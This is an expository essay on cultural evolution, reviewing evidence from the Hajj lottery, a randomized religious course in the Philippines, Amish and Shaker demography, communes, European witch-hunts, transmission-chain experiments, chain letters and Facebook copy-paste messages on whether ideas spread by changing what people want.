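*Culture, human capital, and marital homogamy in France* (Jacquet, 2022) used a 2008 survey of about 21,000 people to estimate how much a little more religious teaching lowered a child's chance of a university degree. This reduction was 8 to 13 times as large for children of Muslim parents as for children of Christian parents. Minorities did put more effort into passing on their religion, as Bisin and Verdier predict. But of the three causes Jacquet compared, differences in how much parents cared about doing so explained most of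 the variation, followed by parents' own education and then the tendency to try harder when one's religion is rare.

American evidence is mixed. In *Religious Intermarriage*, Bisin, Topa and Verdier (2004) fitted a similar model to surveys from 1972 to 1996. They argue that forecasts that ignore the effort members of minority religions make to marry one another will underestimate how well those religions last. But *Cultural Transmission and Socialization Spillovers in Education* reports that highly educated American parents put in more effort when their children already spend time with children from similar families, which is the opposite of what the basic model assumes. If this were true of values in general, it would favour whichever value was already common.

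### Runaway prestige

People also look for signs of success when choosing whom to copy, and then copy much else about that person. Researchers call this indirect bias. Boyd and Richerson argued in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) that it can start a runaway process.

Suppose people in a town judge families by their weddings. Young couples admire the families who held large ones, and learn from them both to hold a large wedding and to believe that good families hold them. The people who value large weddings therefore tend to be the ones who had them. As this taste spreads, the families with the largest weddings attract still more imitators, who also acquire the taste, and within a few decades a wedding that once impressed everyone looks stingy. Biologists explain the peacock's tail in much the same way. Peahens prefer long tails, and their chicks inherit both the tail and the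 preference.

Simple arithmetic shows when weddings stop growing. Suppose the pressure towards larger weddings equals the strength of the taste for them minus half the size of the wedding, because a family in debt is less appealing to copy. If the average taste rises by r when average wedding size rises by one unit, each extra unit of size changes the pressure by r − 0.5. If the pressure starts at 1 and r is 0.3, it falls by 0.2 per unit, and weddings stop growing after five units. If r is 0.6, the pressure rises by 0.1 per unit and weddings keep growing.

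Steeply rising costs will therefore end the process eventually. Anything that separates the taste from the marker, and so lowers r, will also end it. For example, couples might get their ideas about weddings from magazines and their budgets from their parents. The process also stalls if everyone's wedding is the same size, since nobody then stands out, or if the town starts admiring something else.

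People in real towns usually admire several things at once. Richerson and Boyd (2005), in *Not By Genes Alone*, point out that some prestige comes from charisma and some from holding office, and that some of it counts only locally. They also say that the strengths of the various forces in actual cases are "scarcely known". *Formalising prestige bias* compares two definitions of prestige in a computer model and finds that they can affect cultural change differently. In the fashion model described earlier, a copied taste eventually collapses because the people who have it keep changing, but the wedding arithmetic doesn't include this turnover. To tell which model fits, researchers would have to record people's tastes and weddings over many years.

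Genes can also be involved in a related process. *Runaway cultural niche construction* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2011) simulates a cultural practice that changes local conditions and becomes associated with a genetic trait that does well in those conditions. The practice and the trait can then become more common together, even when the practice itself reduces fitness.

### Large families and small ones

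A wish for many children can spread without any outsiders adopting it, provided enough of the children keep it. The group's growth factor per generation is the number of births per adult multiplied by the share of children who stay in the group. If couples have five children and 60% of them stay, the group grows by a factor of 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5. If fewer than 40% stay, it shrinks. The Amish are the usual example of a group with both large families and high retention.

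Birth rates also affect the balance between two groups of parents. In the version of the parental model where Bisin and Verdier give the groups different birth rates, the balance depends on each group's births multiplied by its effort. If devout parents with A at 0.6 have three children for every two that other parents have, and B is 0.3, the devout share settles at three quarters instead of two thirds. Having 50% more children has the same effect on the share as minding 50% more, which would raise A to 0.9.

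It is harder to explain why a wish for few children spreads, since people who have it leave fewer children to inherit it. One explanation is the conflict between prestige and child-rearing described earlier. *Hail Richerson & Boyd* quotes Richerson and Boyd applying it to professional jobs, which people are more likely to get if they delay having children. They add that Amish and Hutterite customs keep members from seeking prestige this way, which would explain why both groups still have large families despite being fairly wealthy.

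Ihara and Feldman (2004), in *Cultural niche construction and the evolution of small family size*, modelled this idea with two learned traits. One affects how many children people have. The other is a general predisposition, such as valuing education, that children learn from their parents. As the predisposition becomes more common, children learn more about family size from influential adults other than their parents, and people with few children are more likely to become influential. Valuing education is a regulatory trait, in the sense used earlier, because it alters whom children learn from. According to *Niche construction in the human sciences*, the result is that a preference for small families follows once a norm favouring education spreads.

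A simplified version shows how much the spread of a preference for small families depends on who teaches children. Suppose people who want small families have half as many children as everyone else but are three times as likely to become teachers, and each child learns about family size from either a parent or a teacher.

| Share of children who learn from teachers | Eventual share of people who want small families |
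|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 70% | 100% |

The wish for small families dies out when fewer than 20% of children learn from teachers, because the lost births outweigh the teachers' influence. It takes over completely when more than 60% do. If people with small families were only one and a half times as likely as others to become teachers, the wish could spread only if more than half of all children learned from teachers.

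Kendal, Ihara and Feldman (2005), in *Cultural niche construction with application to fertility control*, conclude that this kind of process can help bring about the demographic transition, in which birth rates fall after death rates do. Denton, Kendal and colleagues published a 2023 version under the same title, in which people can learn to accept contraception from peers as well as parents and can conform to the local norm. Conformity would hold back a new practice while few people accept it and protect it once most do. Borenstein, Kendal and Feldman (2006), in *Cultural niche construction in a metapopulation*, extend the approach to several linked populations.

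These models show that a wish for small families could spread through influential people, but not that it did. Lower child mortality, costlier schooling and better contraception would reduce births even without this influence. A census can show whether teachers and officials have fewer children than other people, but it's much harder to find out how many children got their ideas about family size from a teacher, because parents often choose teachers who agree with them. Sources of influence also differ from one trait to another. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours* (2026) found that people were more likely to adopt a trait when their parents and peers shared it, but that influences from elsewhere mattered more for some traits, especially left-wing views and lack of religion.

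## Evidence from religious groups and communes

The effects of religion are hard to study because believers often differ from other people before they adopt a religion. A man who prays more after a pilgrimage may do so because of the journey, or he may have gone because he was already becoming more devout. Two studies avoid this problem because participation was decided at random.

### The Hajj lottery

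The Hajj is the pilgrimage to Mecca, a duty for every Muslim who can afford it. Saudi Arabia limits the number of pilgrims from each country, and Pakistan allocates most of its government visas by lottery. In *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj* (2009), Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer compared winners and losers of the lottery for the January 2006 Hajj. Nearly 135,000 people entered and 59% won. Winners and losers had similar ages, education and other characteristics on their application forms, as expected from a fair draw.

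Five to eight months after the pilgrimage, surveyors interviewed 1,605 Sunni applicants in Punjab. Of the winners, 99% had gone to Mecca, but so had 11% of the losers, who found places by other routes. The researchers allowed for this when they estimated the effect of going. In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect of going = (winners' average − losers' average) / (0.99 − 0.11)

If winners scored 4.4 points higher than losers on some question, the estimated effect of the pilgrimage itself would be 5 points.

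Pilgrims became more observant. An index of practices that Muslims everywhere accept, such as prayer and fasting, rose by 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The share who regularly fasted outside Ramadan nearly doubled, to about 9%. South Asian customs such as using amulets became a little less common. Some of what pilgrims wanted for their families and country also changed.

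| Answer | Without the Hajj | With the Hajj |
|---|---|---|
| Wants daughters or granddaughters to work | 54% | 60% |
| Wants girls to attend school | 93% | 96% |
| Thinks peace with India is important | 91% | 96% |
| Thinks Osama bin Laden's goals are wrong | 6.8% | 13.1% |

Pilgrims knew no more formal doctrine than the others, were no more hostile to the West, and were no more willing to question a husband's authority at home. They reported worse physical health afterwards, especially the women, who also reported more distress.

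These are survey answers, so some pilgrims may already have held these views and felt freer to voice them after visiting Mecca. Surveyors also reached more winners than losers, though the results held up in areas where they reached both about equally. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the whole pattern. Pilgrims in small parties, who had more chance to mix with foreigners, came to think better of other nationalities than those in large parties did. Opinions of Indonesians, the largest group of foreign pilgrims, improved the most.

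In the models of copying, the attitudes that spread most tend to make people less open to other ideas. The Hajj has lasted for some fourteen centuries, yet it seems to make people more open, at least among Pakistanis. It nearly doubled the share of Pakistani pilgrims who prayed in mosques belonging to another school of thought, from a base of 4.9%. Clingingsmith and colleagues suggest that this helps Islam survive as one religion. Sunni Islam has no central authority, and the Hajj could keep distant branches from growing apart by drawing pilgrims towards common practices.

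That is plausible but untested. The study didn't measure whether pilgrims' children or neighbours became more devout. Its closest measure was an index of social life that included how often people visited others and gave advice, and the pilgrimage had no detectable effect on it. So there is good evidence that the Hajj changes what pilgrims want, but no evidence that they then do more to pass on their faith.

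### A religious course in the Philippines

Bryan, Choi and Karlan ran a more direct experiment, which they published as *Randomizing Religion* (2021). They worked with International Care Ministries, an evangelical Protestant charity that runs a 15-week course for very poor families. According to J-PAL's *Belief Systems and Poverty Alleviation in the Philippines*, the sample was 7,999 households in 320 communities, most of them Catholic. The researchers assigned each community at random to one of four groups of 80:

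- religious lessons with training in health and earning a living
- the health and livelihood training without the religious lessons
- the religious lessons without that training
- no course at all

Pastors taught the religious lessons, which covered Protestant doctrine and good works. The charity also gave food supplements and medical help to the families who had only the religious lessons, so comparing them with families who got nothing mixes the effect of the lessons with the effect of the aid. Comparing families who took the full course with families who took it without the religious lessons avoids this problem.

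Six months after the course, people who had taken the religious lessons scored 0.08 to 0.13 standard deviations higher on measures of religiosity. Their incomes were about 9% higher, perhaps because they had become more persevering. But they didn't consume more, work longer hours or report greater life satisfaction.

After 30 months the gains in religiosity and income had faded, and the only remaining change was in religious affiliation. People who had the religious lessons were 3.6 percentage points less likely to call themselves Catholic than people in communities with no course, where 70% did. Some of those who had the lessons had become Protestant.

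Researchers therefore need to measure a change of church separately from a change in how much someone cares about religion. If keen members bring in most recruits, the course had probably lost most of its recruiting power by then, but it might still have mattered if most recruits are children who go to whichever church their parents attend. The trial didn't track either kind of recruitment.

The fading is also a reason for caution about the Hajj results, because the pilgrims were surveyed only once, within eight months of the pilgrimage. A pilgrimage that people save four years for may well affect them more deeply than 15 weekly lessons of 90 minutes each, but the effects on religious practice were of roughly similar size after about six months.

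### The Amish and the Shakers

Long-lived groups give the opposite kind of evidence. Their numbers over decades are easy to find, but chance didn't decide who belonged to them.

The Amish numbered about 421,200 in June 2026, and very few outsiders join them. They average five or more children per family, and at least 85% of the children join the church as young adults, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*. By the previous section's calculation, each generation should be at least twice as large as the last. The population has in fact doubled roughly every 20 years. It was about 177,910 in 2000, according to the college's *Amish Population Profile 2025*.

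The Shakers, a Christian sect that came to America in 1774, require celibacy. According to Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, they had about 5,000 members at their peak before the Civil War and 855 in 1900. By early 2025, two remained, in a village in Maine. WBUR's *With new member in Maine* (2025) reports that Sister April Baxter has since joined them.

A celibate sect has to replace every member by conversion or adoption. If it has 5,000 members who each stay for 30 years, it needs about 167 recruits a year to keep its size. The Shakers took in orphans and children from destitute families, but few of these children stayed once they grew up, and stricter state laws later ended the adoptions. The Shakers were also reluctant to evangelise. The Maine Secretary of State's office attributes their decline largely to celibacy, but they might have declined much less if they had stayed celibate and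 sent out more missionaries. Catholic religious orders are also celibate, but they recruit from a church whose other members have children.

So a creed can require its members to change greatly how they live, and shrink because of it. But the contrast with the Amish can't show that Amish teaching makes people want large families. Amish children grow up among relatives who nearly all have many children, and they usually leave school after the eighth grade. The 85% includes people who join the church because they love the life, people who don't want to lose their family's company, and people who don't see how they would earn a living elsewhere.

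### Why strict communes lasted

*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) examines records of 83 religious and secular communes in nineteenth-century America, including the taboos and rituals each required of its members. According to an account in *The Economist*, quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, religious communes lasted longer the more they demanded, but demands made no such difference in secular communes. In any one year, a secular commune was up to four times as likely to break up as a religious one. For example, if the yearly chance of dissolving is 5% for a religious commune and 20% for a secular one, 60% of the religious communes and 11% of the secular ones survive after ten years.

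One possible explanation is that giving up meat, money and marriage for a community makes people care more about it. In *Why aren't we all Hutterites?*, Sosis asks why people accept the short-term burdens of ritual for the long-term benefits of cooperation. Part of the answer may be that performing a ritual strengthens belief, which makes the next ritual feel less burdensome.

But strict rules can help a commune last longer without changing anyone in it. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994) that churches suffer from people who enjoy the singing and the company but do little of the work, and that strict rules put these people off. In a hypothetical example, 100 people are thinking of joining a commune. Half are keen, with a 95% chance of staying through any given year, and half are lukewarm, with a 60% chance. A rule against alcohol turns away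 40 of the lukewarm and none of the keen, which raises the expected share of members who stay through the first year from about 78% to 89%.

| | No rule | Rule against alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| People who join | 100 | 60 |
| Still members after five years | about 43 | about 39 |
| Share of joiners who stayed | 43% | 66% |

The strict commune appears to be much better at keeping members, but it has slightly fewer of them than the easygoing one, and they are exactly as committed as when they arrived. It may still last longer, because nearly all its members do their share of the work, while the easygoing commune spent years feeding people who were about to leave.

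Iannaccone also pointed out that rules can change what people do without changing their tastes. If a church forbids dancing and the cinema, its members have fewer other ways to spend a Saturday evening, so they come to choir practice. If the church lifted the ban, they might stop coming. This effect is harder to tell apart from a real change in wants, because members would become more active after joining in either case.

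The difference between religious and secular communes is some evidence against the view that sacrifices only screen out uncommitted people, because giving up coffee should test a socialist's commitment about as well as a Christian's. According to *The Economist*, rules also need a certain kind of belief behind them, and the belief that God requires the sacrifice would be one. But communes that last for decades have time to add rules, so their longevity could explain some of their strictness.

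More recent evidence is less favourable to religion. Bader, Mencken and Parker, in *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, studied 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival once they took other factors into account. A commune's size, its age and whether it owned its land did matter. Religion could still help indirectly. If shared faith helps a commune attract members and raise money for land, adjusting for size and land ownership hides that benefit.

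Sacrifices might also persuade the people who see them. Henrich argues in *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion* that learners look for signs that a person means what they say, and that acts such as animal sacrifice or martyrdom provide them. For example, a preacher who has given away his house is more convincing than one who only recommends doing so. A practice that demands sacrifice could then gain new followers even if it didn't change what the preacher himself wanted.

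Researchers can separate screening from change by randomising people after they have selected themselves, as the Hajj lottery does. Every applicant had already deposited about $2,000, two and a half times Pakistan's income per person, and fewer than 1% withdrew. Any screening therefore happened before the draw and can't explain later differences between winners and losers. A commune with more applicants than beds could also hold a lottery, and the applicants it turned away would make a good comparison group.

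### The medieval Church and the family

Schulz, Bahrami-Rad, Beauchamp and Henrich made a far more ambitious claim in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (2019). The medieval Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, banned marriage between cousins, eventually including very distant ones, and discouraged other customs that held clans together. They argued that this broke up large kin groups and forced people to deal with strangers instead of relying on a clan, which over many generations made them more individualistic, less conformist and more willing to trust and help people outside the family.

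Schulz and colleagues compared 24 psychological measures with records of how long each population had lived under the Western Church and how strong its kinship ties were. They found correlations between countries, between regions within Europe, and among children of immigrants who lived in the same European country but whose parents came from different places. The last comparison is the most informative because these people live under the same laws and in the same economy, so much of the difference between them probably came through their families or communities.

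The Church may not have caused it, however. Bishops settled where there were towns, roads and cooperative kings, and any of these might have weakened clans or encouraged trade with strangers. Neighbouring regions also resemble each other for many reasons, so a map with hundreds of regions contains much less independent evidence than it appears to. Historians disagree about how far ordinary people obeyed the marriage rules, and about whether small households were already common in north-western Europe before the rules arrived. The hypothesis is serious, but a correlation spanning a thousand years is much weaker evidence than random assignment by lottery.

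It is also unclear what the Church gained from individualism. The anthropologist Jack Goody argued in 1983 that people with fewer recognised heirs left more land to the Church, which would make the marriage rules profitable. But that benefit comes from the shortage of heirs, so the Church would have received it whether or not anyone became more individualistic. Individualism may even have hurt the Church later, when many Europeans decided they could read the Bible for themselves.

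### Witch-hunts

Between about 1430 and 1750, Europeans killed tens of thousands of people they accused of serving the Devil as witches. Hofhuis and Boudry (2019) argue in *‘Viral’ Hunts* that ideas about witchcraft evolved features that kept the persecutions going, even though hardly anyone benefited.

People had long believed in harmful magic without hunting witches on a large scale. In the fifteenth century a new combination of beliefs appeared in the western Alps. Witches were said to make a pact with the Devil, fly at night, and meet at gatherings called sabbats. Witchcraft was also considered so secret and dangerous that courts could drop their usual limits on torture. These beliefs reinforced each other. Torture produced confessions, and because every witch was supposed to have seen others at the sabbat, interrogators demanded names. Since witches could supposedly fly, the people named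 could live far away.

The growth of a witch hunt depended heavily on how many people each suspect named. Suppose a court arrests and tortures one in twenty of the people named. If each suspect names 20 people, every arrest leads on average to one more, and the hunt barely keeps going. If each names 60, every arrest leads on average to three more, and a single arrest leads to 243 in the fifth round, unless the court runs out of people to accuse.

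Interrogators in witch trials had usually been satisfied with the names of up to 20 supposed accomplices, but in about 1590 one suspect around Trier, in western Germany, named 60. The authorities there burned hundreds of people, including Dietrich Flade, the president of the university, who had earlier supervised witch trials. News sheets and sermons spread the story across Europe, and Peter Binsfeld, a bishop who had taken part in the trials, wrote a well-known book on how to persecute witches. People elsewhere learned from Trier to expect large sabbats (gatherings of witches), listen to child witnesses and accept weak proof, and several German towns then held their own enormous hunts.

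In the province of Holland, by contrast, people who believed in sabbats at all pictured a modest dance with a few witches, and trials seldom led to more than a few executions, so there was little to write about. Hofhuis and Boudry see this as a form of selection, in which the versions of the belief that happened to cause the biggest hunts got the most publicity, and so more people adopted them.

Hofhuis and Boudry argue, with many recent historians, that the records of the witch hunts show frightened people and no hidden plan. Earlier scholars had proposed that clergy used the hunts against religious rivals, that the rich used them to distract the poor, that men used them to keep women down, or that officials wanted the victims' money. But about a quarter of the victims were men, women regularly made accusations, trials were expensive, and persecutors rarely ended up with the victims' property.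 The hunts also didn't strengthen the towns that held them. Some people surely did settle scores or make money, but too few to explain the scale of the hunts.

Deliberate design doesn't explain it well either. Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar and one of the keenest promoters of witch-hunting, published the *Hammer of Witches* in 1487 to encourage persecution. He mentioned the sabbat only in passing, and a long lull in the trials followed, so he apparently didn't know which belief would best promote witch-hunting.

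This case is impressive, but it rests on a handful of episodes. Big hunts left more records than small ones, so historians can easily overestimate how often big hunts inspired others. Bad harvests in the same decades would also have made many towns look for culprits at once, even without news from Trier. A stronger test would take a large sample of trial records and manuals, count the number of people reported at the sabbat in each, and check whether later courts borrowed more from those with higher numbers, after controlling for weather and distance.

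Belief in witches also probably did not change what people wanted. A farmer who denounced his neighbour in 1600 wanted his children and cattle to live, just as a farmer in 1500 did, but he had a false belief about how to protect them. If someone had convinced him that she was harmless, he would presumably have left her alone. The belief was harmful and good at spreading, but it did not clearly change preferences.

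### Can ideas be parasites?

Hofhuis and Boudry compare witch beliefs to a virus, which spreads at the expense of the people it infects. They use the comparison as a way of thinking and don't assume that beliefs have aims. Many researchers who study culture still dislike it.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber objects that people don't copy ideas closely enough for selection to shape them as it shapes viruses. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), he considers people copying a drawing one after another. A meaningless scribble soon turns into something else, while a five-pointed star survives only because each person recognises it and draws a star from their own knowledge. On this view, people rebuild an idea each time they hear it, and it drifts towards whatever they find easy to remember or interesting to repeat. Olivier Morin argued similarly in *How Traditions Live and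 Die* (2016) that traditions last because many people find them appealing and have many chances to pass them on, and that faithful imitation matters much less.

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, doubts that people would accept such ideas. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) he argues that people are fairly good at rejecting claims that conflict with what they know or that come from someone with an interest in fooling them. Propaganda and advertising mostly fail when they contradict what the audience already thinks. Many false beliefs survive because they do their holders little harm. Someone can repeat a wild rumour for years and never act on it. If that is right, people should resist an idea more strongly the more it would harm them.

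In *Replicate after reading* (2018), Boudry agrees with Sperber that people rebuild ideas, but says that whether this counts as copying depends on how much detail one looks at. Two judges might describe the sabbat differently, one with goats and one with broomsticks. If both conclude that a witch can name dozens of accomplices, they have preserved the belief that makes hunts grow, and selection can act on that belief while the other details vary. This reply is sound, but Boudry still has to show that judges got the belief from other towns, since judges with similar fears might have invented it independently.

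The witch-hunts also suggest an answer to Mercier. Witch beliefs fit people's existing fears of the Devil, of magic and of women, and a careful person who asked for evidence would have been shown many confessions. Resistance came late. Within a few decades, Trier's own record-keepers described the hunt with anguish, and the city never held another on that scale. Large hunts seldom happened twice in the same place. So people learned from the harm, roughly as Mercier would expect, but by then the belief had spread to towns where people hadn't yet learned from it.

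Boudry and Hofhuis claim only that certain systems of false belief work against their holders' interests, which is less than the word "parasite" suggests. They reject the view that all culture consists of selfish agents, calling it "a somewhat sinister worldview". *Parasites of the mind* (2018) also doesn't count an idea as a parasite just because its holders leave fewer children, so the beliefs of a contented Shaker wouldn't qualify. Sperber and Mercier could accept that ideas sometimes work against their holders' interests and still be right that this is rare. Even rare cases can last a long time, as the witch-hunts did for about three centuries.

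### The three tests

Applied to these cases, the tests from the beginning give very uneven results.

| Case | Did preferences change? | Did the idea cause the change? | Did the change help the idea spread or last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hajj | Yes, by pilgrims' own account | Yes, the lottery shows it | Not measured |
| Philippine course | Probably, but the gain in religiosity faded within 30 months | Yes, random assignment shows it | Not measured |
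| Amish | Unknown, as nobody measured wants separately | Unknown | Large families and high retention help, whatever causes them |
| Shakers | Unknown, as celibacy may suit those who join | Unknown | Celibacy hurt |
| Strict religious communes | Unknown | Unknown, as costs also screen people out | Strict communes lasted longer, perhaps for other reasons |
| Church marriage rules | Probably, over centuries | Disputed | Unclear |
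| Witch-hunts | Fears changed, but perhaps not basic wants | Probably, for the fears | Fear led to hunts, and large hunts probably spread the belief |

Researchers could fill in the last column most easily for the Hajj. They could interview the children and neighbours of winners and losers, and see whether winners' relatives pray more or apply for the pilgrimage themselves. They would have to do this soon after the lottery. At the time of the study, Pakistan automatically gave visas to applicants who had lost in the two previous years, so within a few years most losers who kept applying would have been to Mecca too.

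## Evidence from copying experiments and chain letters

The Hajj study followed pilgrims, but not the people they talked to back home. Psychologists can follow an idea from one person to the next with a transmission chain, which works like the children's game of Telephone. One person reads a text and later writes down what they remember. The next person reads that version and does the same, and so on. Researchers usually run several chains from the same starting text, because a change that appears in most of them is unlikely to be one person's slip. The participants are usually people, but researchers now also build chains from language models.

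The psychologist Frederic Bartlett published the first of these experiments in 1932. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) describes how Bartlett's English participants reduced Native American folk tales to their gist. They also dropped supernatural events that made no sense to them, or replaced those events with something more familiar.

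### Which stories survive retelling

Later experiments looked for content biases, which are tendencies to notice, remember or pass on some kinds of content more than others. In 2006, Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar compared gossip, such as an illicit affair, with text about one person acting alone or about the physical environment. *Data and reanalysis in R for Mesoudi, Whiten & Dunbar (2006)* explains the scoring, which counted how many of the original statements each participant recalled. Gossip survived better than the non-social text, but dull social events, such as someone getting directions, survived just as well as gossip. People apparently remember stories about social interactions better, even when the stories aren't scandalous.

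In *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex*, Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn (2015) had 60 adults pass real urban legends along chains, with each legend cut to about 90 words. Some legends were about relationships, some were about dangers such as contaminated food, and some combined the two. For comparison, participants also passed along a text about how Cheddar Gorge formed. They recalled all three kinds of legend more accurately than the text about the gorge, and they recalled the legends about relationships more accurately than those about danger alone.

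A small advantage in how well people remember a story grows as the story passes along a chain. If each person keeps 90% of one story and 80% of another, 66% of the first and 41% of the second remain after four retellings.

Memory is only one stage of transmission. *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* (Stubbersfield, 2022) separates choosing what to read, remembering it, and choosing what to pass on, which roughly match the first three terms of Heylighen's formula. In an ordinary chain experiment, participants don't choose what to read or pass on, because the experimenter gives them a text and asks them to reproduce it. When Stubbersfield and colleagues had another 30 people rank the legends by how much they wanted to read them or pass them on, they found no significant difference between the types. The sample was small, and the ranking of headlines included no neutral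 text, so a headline about danger might still rank above one about geology.

Disgust seems to affect which stories people choose to read. Eriksson and Coultas (2014) let people pick an urban legend from its headline, and the more disgusting ones were more popular. Threats have a different advantage. According to Stubbersfield's review, people believe information about hazards more readily than about benefits, and they judge someone who mentions a threat to be more competent.

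All of these experiments treat participants' preferences as fixed and measure which content fits their existing tastes and memories. A story about adultery could pass through ten people without making any of them like such stories more. The results are therefore good evidence for the kind of steady, shared preferences that Acerbi and de Courson put in their model, but they don't test whether ideas can spread by changing what people want.

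Some findings hint that these tastes are partly learned. One experiment in the review found that Russians paid more attention to negative material than Americans did. People who think the world is dangerous are also quicker to believe warnings. A scare story that convinced someone the world is dangerous would make them quicker to believe the next one, though this would be a change in belief, not preference. An experimenter could test whether such stories also change preferences by measuring people's taste for them before the chain and again a month later.

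### Chain letters

A participant in a chain retells a story because the experimenter asks. A chain letter contains its own request. For centuries, Europeans circulated "letters from heaven", supposedly written by God, which offered protection to whoever owned one. In about 1905 shorter letters in English began to ask for a fixed number of copies by a deadline. The mathematician Daniel VanArsdale has collected more than 900 dated paper letters, which he analyses in *Chain Letter Evolution* (1998). A luck letter of the 1980s typically had these parts:

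| Part | Typical content |
|---|---|
| Promise | Good luck within four days |
| Instruction | Send 20 copies to people who need good luck |
| Deadline | The letter must leave your hands within 96 hours |
| Encouraging story | An air force officer received $70,000 |
| Threatening story | Gene Welch didn't pass the letter on, and lost his wife six days after receiving it |

VanArsdale found that the descendants of a single chain letter repeatedly replaced all competing letters. In 1979 somebody added a postscript that ended "It works". Of the seven letters of this type in his archive from 1978 and 1979, three have the postscript. All 160 from 1980 onward have it or seem to descend from letters that did. The archive isn't a random sample of the letters in circulation, since it came from folklorists, newspapers and online auctions, but the sampling could hardly explain so complete a change.

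The advantage needn't have been large. Suppose that out of every 100 people who receive a letter, five each send 20 copies. That makes 100 new letters, so the number in circulation stays the same. If a new postscript leads one more person in 100 to send 20 copies, the 100 letters become 120. At one round a week, their number doubles about every 27 days, and 20 copies become about 26 million in 18 months, provided people don't tire of them first.

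VanArsdale can't tell whether the postscript or another change to the letter did more to persuade that one extra person. The letter with the postscript also promised luck only to readers who sent it on, whereas earlier versions had promised luck simply for receiving it. When the letter moved to the internet, people soon dropped the postscript but kept this condition, which is slight evidence that the condition mattered more.

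Bennett, Li and Ma (2003) worked out a family tree for 33 chain letters in *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*. They measured how closely two letters were related by compressing them separately and then together. Two letters that share a lot of text take up much less space when compressed together, because the program stores the shared part only once. The tree showed that the parts a letter needs to get copied hardly changed. Names changed constantly, and the 33 letters contain 25 different names for the original author. Someone apparently combined two letters, since one of the 33 has details from two separate branches of the tree.

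Some successful changes were accidents. VanArsdale thinks a demand for 24 copies began when someone miscopied a letter that asked for five copies within 24 hours. Well-meant changes could fail. Around 1981 someone cut a story about an unbeliever's death from a letter, probably out of conscience, and letters without the story soon disappeared from the archive. VanArsdale suspects that these letters frightened too few people. But he has only a handful of them, and rival letters with catchy new titles appeared at about the same time.

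Chain letters clearly spread while leaving their holders worse off. VanArsdale estimates that Americans received more than two billion luck letters between 1970 and 2000, and nobody got anything from them except relief from a worry the letters had caused. But they probably didn't change what most people wanted. Like the stories about witches, they gave people a false belief about how to keep their families safe.

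### Copying and pasting on Facebook

Facebook users were passing round similar messages in 2009, and the company had a record of nearly every copy. There was no share button yet, so anyone who wanted to repeat a friend's post had to copy and paste the text or retype it, and many people changed it. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) studied 4,087 of these messages, with over 460 million copies in total, from April 2009 to October 2011.

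To find where a post came from, the researchers compared it with the versions of the same message that the user's friends had already posted. They took the closest match as its parent, measuring closeness by how many characters someone would have to add or delete to turn one text into the other. Changing "thinks that" to "agrees that" counts as ten, because five letters are deleted and five are added. If two versions matched equally well, they chose the more recent. They counted a post as a new version if it matched none of the friends' versions exactly.

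One of the messages said that no one should die because they can't afford health care, or go broke because they get sick, and asked readers who agreed to post it for the rest of the day. Users copied that wording more than 470,000 times. About 11% of all copies of the message contained a change. Some people wrote "the next 24 hours" instead of "the rest of the day", and their friends then copied the new wording.

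A few versions of each message became very popular, while most were rarely or never copied. This can happen even if the popular versions are no better written than the rest. Adamic and colleagues found that most of the messages fit well with a model called the Yule process, in which every copy is equally likely to be the next one copied, regardless of its content, and a fixed share of copies contain a change. If changes are rare, the share of versions that reach at least *y* copies is about 1/*y*, so about half of all versions are never copied, one in 100 reaches 100 copies, and one in 10,000 reaches 10,000. Versions that get an early lead gain more because there are more copies of them for people to find. An idea's popularity is therefore poor evidence that anything about the idea made it popular.

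Some wordings were copied more than this model would predict. Versions with the phrase "paste if you agree" averaged 2.84 times as many copies as versions of the same message without it. The figure was 2.85 for "see how many people", 2.59 for "please post this as" and 2.00 for "if you love your". Another common formula was the claim that 95% of readers won't copy the message, but the 5% with some good quality will. Versions with this sort of challenge averaged 10.98 copies, 56% more than the 7.05 for versions in general. The challenge appeared in 144 different messages. In 102 of them, the person who added it had used it before in another message or had a friend who had, so people were probably carrying it from one message to another.

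These figures compare one way of asking with another. Nearly every version contained a request, because Adamic and colleagues found the messages by searching for words such as "copy", "paste" and "repost", so we can't use the figures to measure how much asking helps compared with not asking. The differences may also be somewhat inflated, because the phrases I quoted come from a list of the most successful ones, and some of those will have succeeded partly by luck.

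Versions of the health care message also came to suit different audiences. Adamic and colleagues took the users who had stated their politics and scored them from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative).

| No one should... | Average politics of those who posted it |
|---|---|
| die because they cannot afford health care | −0.87 |
| be frozen in carbonite because they couldn't pay Jabba the Hutt | −0.37 |
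| be without a beer because they cannot afford one | 0.22 |
| die because Obamacare rations their healthcare | 0.96 |

Only about 7% of active American users had listed politics that could be scored this way, and they were probably more interested in politics than most. Still, the gap between the first and last versions is wide. The message reached conservatives because people rewrote it to say something conservatives already believed. That is close to the opposite of an idea that spreads by changing what people want, since the message didn't change its readers, as far as anyone knows.

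### One copy or many

People usually comply with a request to copy a message only once. Only 4.36% of the posts of the health care message came from someone who had posted a version of it before. Similarly, VanArsdale describes how people who had just sent 20 copies of a paper letter tended to throw the next one away. If a message instead changed people's preferences so that they enjoyed spreading it, they would keep doing so without being asked.

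Suppose each post of a message leads an average of 0.8 friends to post it too. If everyone posts it once, 1,000 people lead to 800, then 640, and the message eventually dies out. Now suppose the message also makes people want to repeat it, so each person posts it three times. Because the same friends see it each time, the second and third posts might each lead only half as many of them to post it. Each person still brings in 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.6 others, so 1,000 people lead to 1,600, then 2,560.

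The low rate of repeats doesn't prove that the health care message left its holders unchanged, because Adamic and colleagues traced texts and didn't measure what users cared about before and after posting. Someone who posted the message might have gone on to write other posts about health care or join a campaign.

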